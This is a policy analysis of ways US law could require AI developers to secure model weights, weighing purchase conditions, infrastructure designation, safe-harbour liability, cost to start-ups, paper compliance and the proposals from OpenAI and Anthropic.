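*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) makes the strongest argument for treating AI companies as strategic sites, though it doesn't discuss formal designation. Arnold compares the companies to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories and cites an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, which found that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. For the most dangerous models, Arnold would require government-audited data centres, staff with federal clearances, and rules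 that treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated.

Arnold proposes a White House task force to assign models to tiers, but the secrecy rules would need a statute. The normal classification system covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, which can restrict even information that private scientists produce. A similar law for AI could stop a developer's own foreign researchers from reading about their work.

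### Government help in return for meeting a standard

The government can offer developers help they can't easily buy. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving them intelligence about attackers, access to government teams that test defences, and help vetting staff. CISA's testers, imitating a foreign government, once spent eight months inside a federal agency's network, whereas commercial tests usually last two or three months. When chemical plants had to check their workers against the federal terrorist watchlist, the screening found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

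Mitch and colleagues would offer this help without conditions, as Memorandum 11 does. The government could instead vet a developer's staff and test its network only if the company signed an agreement to meet SL3 and admit inspectors. The agreement would be a binding contract, but if the company broke it, the government's main remedy would be to stop helping.

Agencies could do much of this under existing law. Vetting is harder, because normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, and many AI researchers are not. A lighter check that also covered foreign nationals would need new legal authority. Agencies also lack capacity. CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025, and the agency that handles clearances already had a large backlog.

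The trade would appeal most to companies that already take foreign espionage seriously. Developers that are careless about security or don't want federal testers inside their networks could decline.

### Liability with a safe harbour

A legislature could make developers pay for harm caused by model weights they failed to protect, while giving a defence to those that met a recognised standard. The standard would stay voluntary, but developers that ignored it would not have the defence. Ohio has used this approach for personal data since 2018. A company sued there over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's, and it has a year to catch up when the framework changes. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar defence for developers whose AI models had been certified by approved private bodies.

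The threat of a lawsuit protects personal data fairly well because the victims can usually be identified. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model and uses it quietly for years, nobody may know whom to sue or what harm the theft caused. Liability would therefore be least effective at making developers guard against foreign intelligence services, which are governments' main concern.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy blueprint of the same name, says such a law would have to define the care a developer owes, who can sue, and whether following the standard is a complete defence or only evidence of care. A complete defence gives companies the strongest reason to adopt the standard, but it also protects a company that knows the standard is out of date and does nothing more. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", and Americans for Responsible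 Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would give developers no immunity for passing an inspection. Treating compliance as evidence of care seems the better choice while security standards for AI are so new.

| Route | Authority it needs | Who proposes it | Whom or what it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase condition | Existing purchasing law | Americans for Responsible Innovation, for model tests; Mitch and colleagues, for security | Developers with no federal customers |
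| The Cybersecurity Framework's path | The President's control of agencies, then purchasing law | Liu | The same developers, unless states act |
| Critical infrastructure | The President for the label, Congress for duties | Arnold, who proposes similar treatment without the label | Everyone, until Congress adds duties |
| Help in return for a standard | Mostly existing law, but new authority to vet foreign staff | Mitch and colleagues, who would attach no conditions | Companies that decline |
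| Liability with a safe harbour | A state or federal statute | Ohio's data breach law and California's SB 813 are models | Thefts with no identifiable victim |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint has one sentence on guarding weights. It calls for a federal law requiring "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights" but does not specify a level of protection. "Unreleased" is as ambiguous here as in California's law.

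Other parts of the blueprint could achieve more. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess the most capable developers, covering the security of their models and how they monitor internal use. CAISI would write the assessment standards, which could supply much of the missing detail. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, including unauthorised access to sensitive weights. But this duty covers incidents "involving deployed models", so it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

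OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those laws years before CAISI has the methods and staff to replace them.

Anthropic made broader security proposals the same month. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* identifies both model weights and training infrastructure as targets for state attackers. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's framework would require a "robust" security programme for both, with fines tied to worldwide revenue. According to The Decoder, developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days, and the federal law would override state laws only if it was at least as strict. "Robust" is no easier to test than "appropriate", but the fines could be large enough to influence developers' behaviour.

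Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the essay. According to Khan, Anthropic also wants a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. OpenAI's plan would not let CAISI block a release. Anthropic's proposed regime, like other controls on release, would not by itself secure the weights.

Both companies have money at stake. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026) notes that both were pursuing share listings when the June proposals appeared. A single federal law would give investors more certainty, and a public process for restricting models would protect Anthropic from another order like the June letter. Rules based on what large developers already do would also cost those developers less than they would cost their rivals. Arnold quotes Amodei arguing in 2025 that a federal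 transparency standard would "codify what many major developers are already doing".

This interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, but a fair test of each is whether it would force the company proposing it to change anything. OpenAI's sentence on weights probably wouldn't change what OpenAI does, since the company says it already has such protections. But independent assessors with access to its systems might find problems it would have to fix.

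### Cost and the advantage to incumbents

Opponents can reasonably ask why developers need a mandate to protect weights that are among their most valuable assets. They need one because a developer bears only its own losses from a theft, while other people bear the harm a thief does with the model. Mitch and colleagues found that the government had regulated chemical plants and nuclear reactors for the same reason. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind one that doesn't.

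A mandate would still cost money. In its October 2024 rule on CMMC, the certification scheme for its contractors, the Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 certificate would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Those figures exclude the security measures themselves, which contractors already had to have. For Level 3, the Pentagon also estimated the cost of the added measures, which would be $2.7 million at first plus $490,000 a year for a small company, and $21.1 million plus $4.1 million a year for a larger one. It put the whole programme's cost to industry at about $4 billion a year, spread over more than 200,000 companies.

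At the larger company's rate, Level 3 would cost about $33 million over three years. That is roughly 3% of the $1 billion a developer must spend on AI over the same period to count as large under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. For a developer that only just met Americans for Responsible Innovation's threshold of $100 million a year, the first year would cost about a quarter of its spending on training, though a small team would probably pay closer to the lower estimate. SL4 or SL5 would cost far more than CMMC, and the greatest burden might be slower research. The objection about cost therefore applies to any mandate and becomes stronger as the required level rises.

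A related worry is that expensive rules protect the largest companies from competition. Kristian Stout, innovation director at the International Center for Law & Economics, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that federal review of models could become a bottleneck that only the best-funded companies can get through. He was writing about Order 14409, but a security mandate could have the same effect. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses with fewer than 50 employees already say CMMC and the rules on classified information keep them out of defence work.

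A rule that imposed the same duties on a ten-person start-up as on Google would be badly designed. High spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups, though Khan points out that a growing company would still face the full cost as soon as it crossed the threshold. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties and offering newcomers free federal security tests. Any mandate would still give large companies some advantage, because they have more revenue to cover fixed costs.

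### Rules that age and compliance on paper

Security rules do go out of date. A 2020 federal audit found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. This is mostly a problem with how the rules are designed. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a regulator revise federal standards on a fixed cycle and never lower the required safety margins. The TSA rewrote its pipeline rules after one year. But an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before changing it, so it will always be somewhat slower than attackers.

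The chemical programme had a worse problem in 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire and CISA could no longer enforce the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan would also expire, after nine years, unless Congress renewed it. That would make the law easier to drop if it turned out badly, but Congress could also let it lapse by accident while it was still working.

A more serious criticism is that companies may concentrate on satisfying inspectors instead of stopping attackers. The most relevant evidence comes from the electric grid, where the first mandatory security standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical and applied the main requirements only to those. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer reported that only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power plants had identified even one critical asset. Later versions set fixed criteria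 instead. State laws that let AI developers write their own security promises give them much the same freedom that the early grid standards gave power companies.

In 2019, GAO found further gaps in the grid standards, which didn't fully cover the practices in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Regulators had also limited the full requirements to larger facilities without studying what would happen if attackers hit many smaller ones at once. Yet audits by the federal commission's staff have generally found that most of the practices they examined met the requirements. The mandate thus changed what companies did, but meeting the requirements didn't prove that the grid was safe from a capable attacker.

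Voluntary promises and self-assessment have done worse. When the health department began auditing hospitals and insurers that had assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. A 2019 Pentagon audit found that some contractors did not use multi-factor authentication, although their contracts required it. Outside checks can also fail. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify shops that take payment cards and found that some missed known weaknesses, so insecure shops received certificates.

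Mitch and colleagues compared seven security regimes but couldn't determine which produced the best security because little data on actual breaches was public. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that independent inspections make companies more likely to adopt required measures. Trying to steal a dummy model would show more directly whether those measures work. Under any mandate, companies may comply only on paper, and that risk is greatest when they define their own duties or assess their own compliance.

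### Open-weight developers

A rule requiring developers to keep all model weights secret would in effect ban open-weight models. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this by exempting published weights, and the FRONTIER Act's security clause covers only nonpublic ones. An open-weight developer would still need to protect its training data and code from tampering, since thousands of users might copy a model with a hidden backdoor.

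Purchase conditions could do more damage. If agencies bought only from developers that control every copy of a model, they would exclude open models, even those the agencies could run safely on their own computers. Khan raises a similar concern that OpenAI's proposed ban on government use of unevaluated models could leave agencies with a short list of established suppliers. Agencies could avoid excluding open models by judging each one in the setup they would use to run it.

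Opponents can also ask why the law should punish a company for losing a model it could legally have given away. The best answer is that closed models are generally more capable, and that a developer which finds a model too dangerous to publish should protect it from theft. If open models catch up with the best closed ones, theft will matter less and the case for strict secrecy will weaken. Security rules would harm open-weight developers mainly if they were carelessly drafted.

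### Government leverage

Any mandate gives officials something to use against a company they dislike. Stout fears that a review meant to keep models from foreign adversaries could later be used to pressure developers over lawful content or draw them into surveillance. Stout cites the government's attempts to control encryption in the 1990s as a warning. The Clinton administration promoted the Clipper Chip, a telephone encryption device whose keys the government would hold, and export rules limited the strength of encryption that American companies could sell abroad. Some software kept supporting the weakened encryption long after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to use it.

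The encryption rules weakened products so the government could break them, while a rule about access to weights would strengthen the developer's defences. A published rule would also leave officials less discretion than the unpublished framework and the letter Anthropic received in June.

Other parts of a mandate would be easier to abuse. Officials could delay a critic's inspection or refuse clearances to important researchers. They could also use an emergency order to stop a company's work, although Americans for Responsible Innovation would have such an order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. In its May letter, the group also proposed barring an agency's reviewers from a company's case while the agency was in a legal or contract dispute with that company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why such limits are needed. These limits would reduce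 the government's leverage but not remove it, so this objection applies to every mandate, most strongly to one that lets officials decide who may work at a private company.
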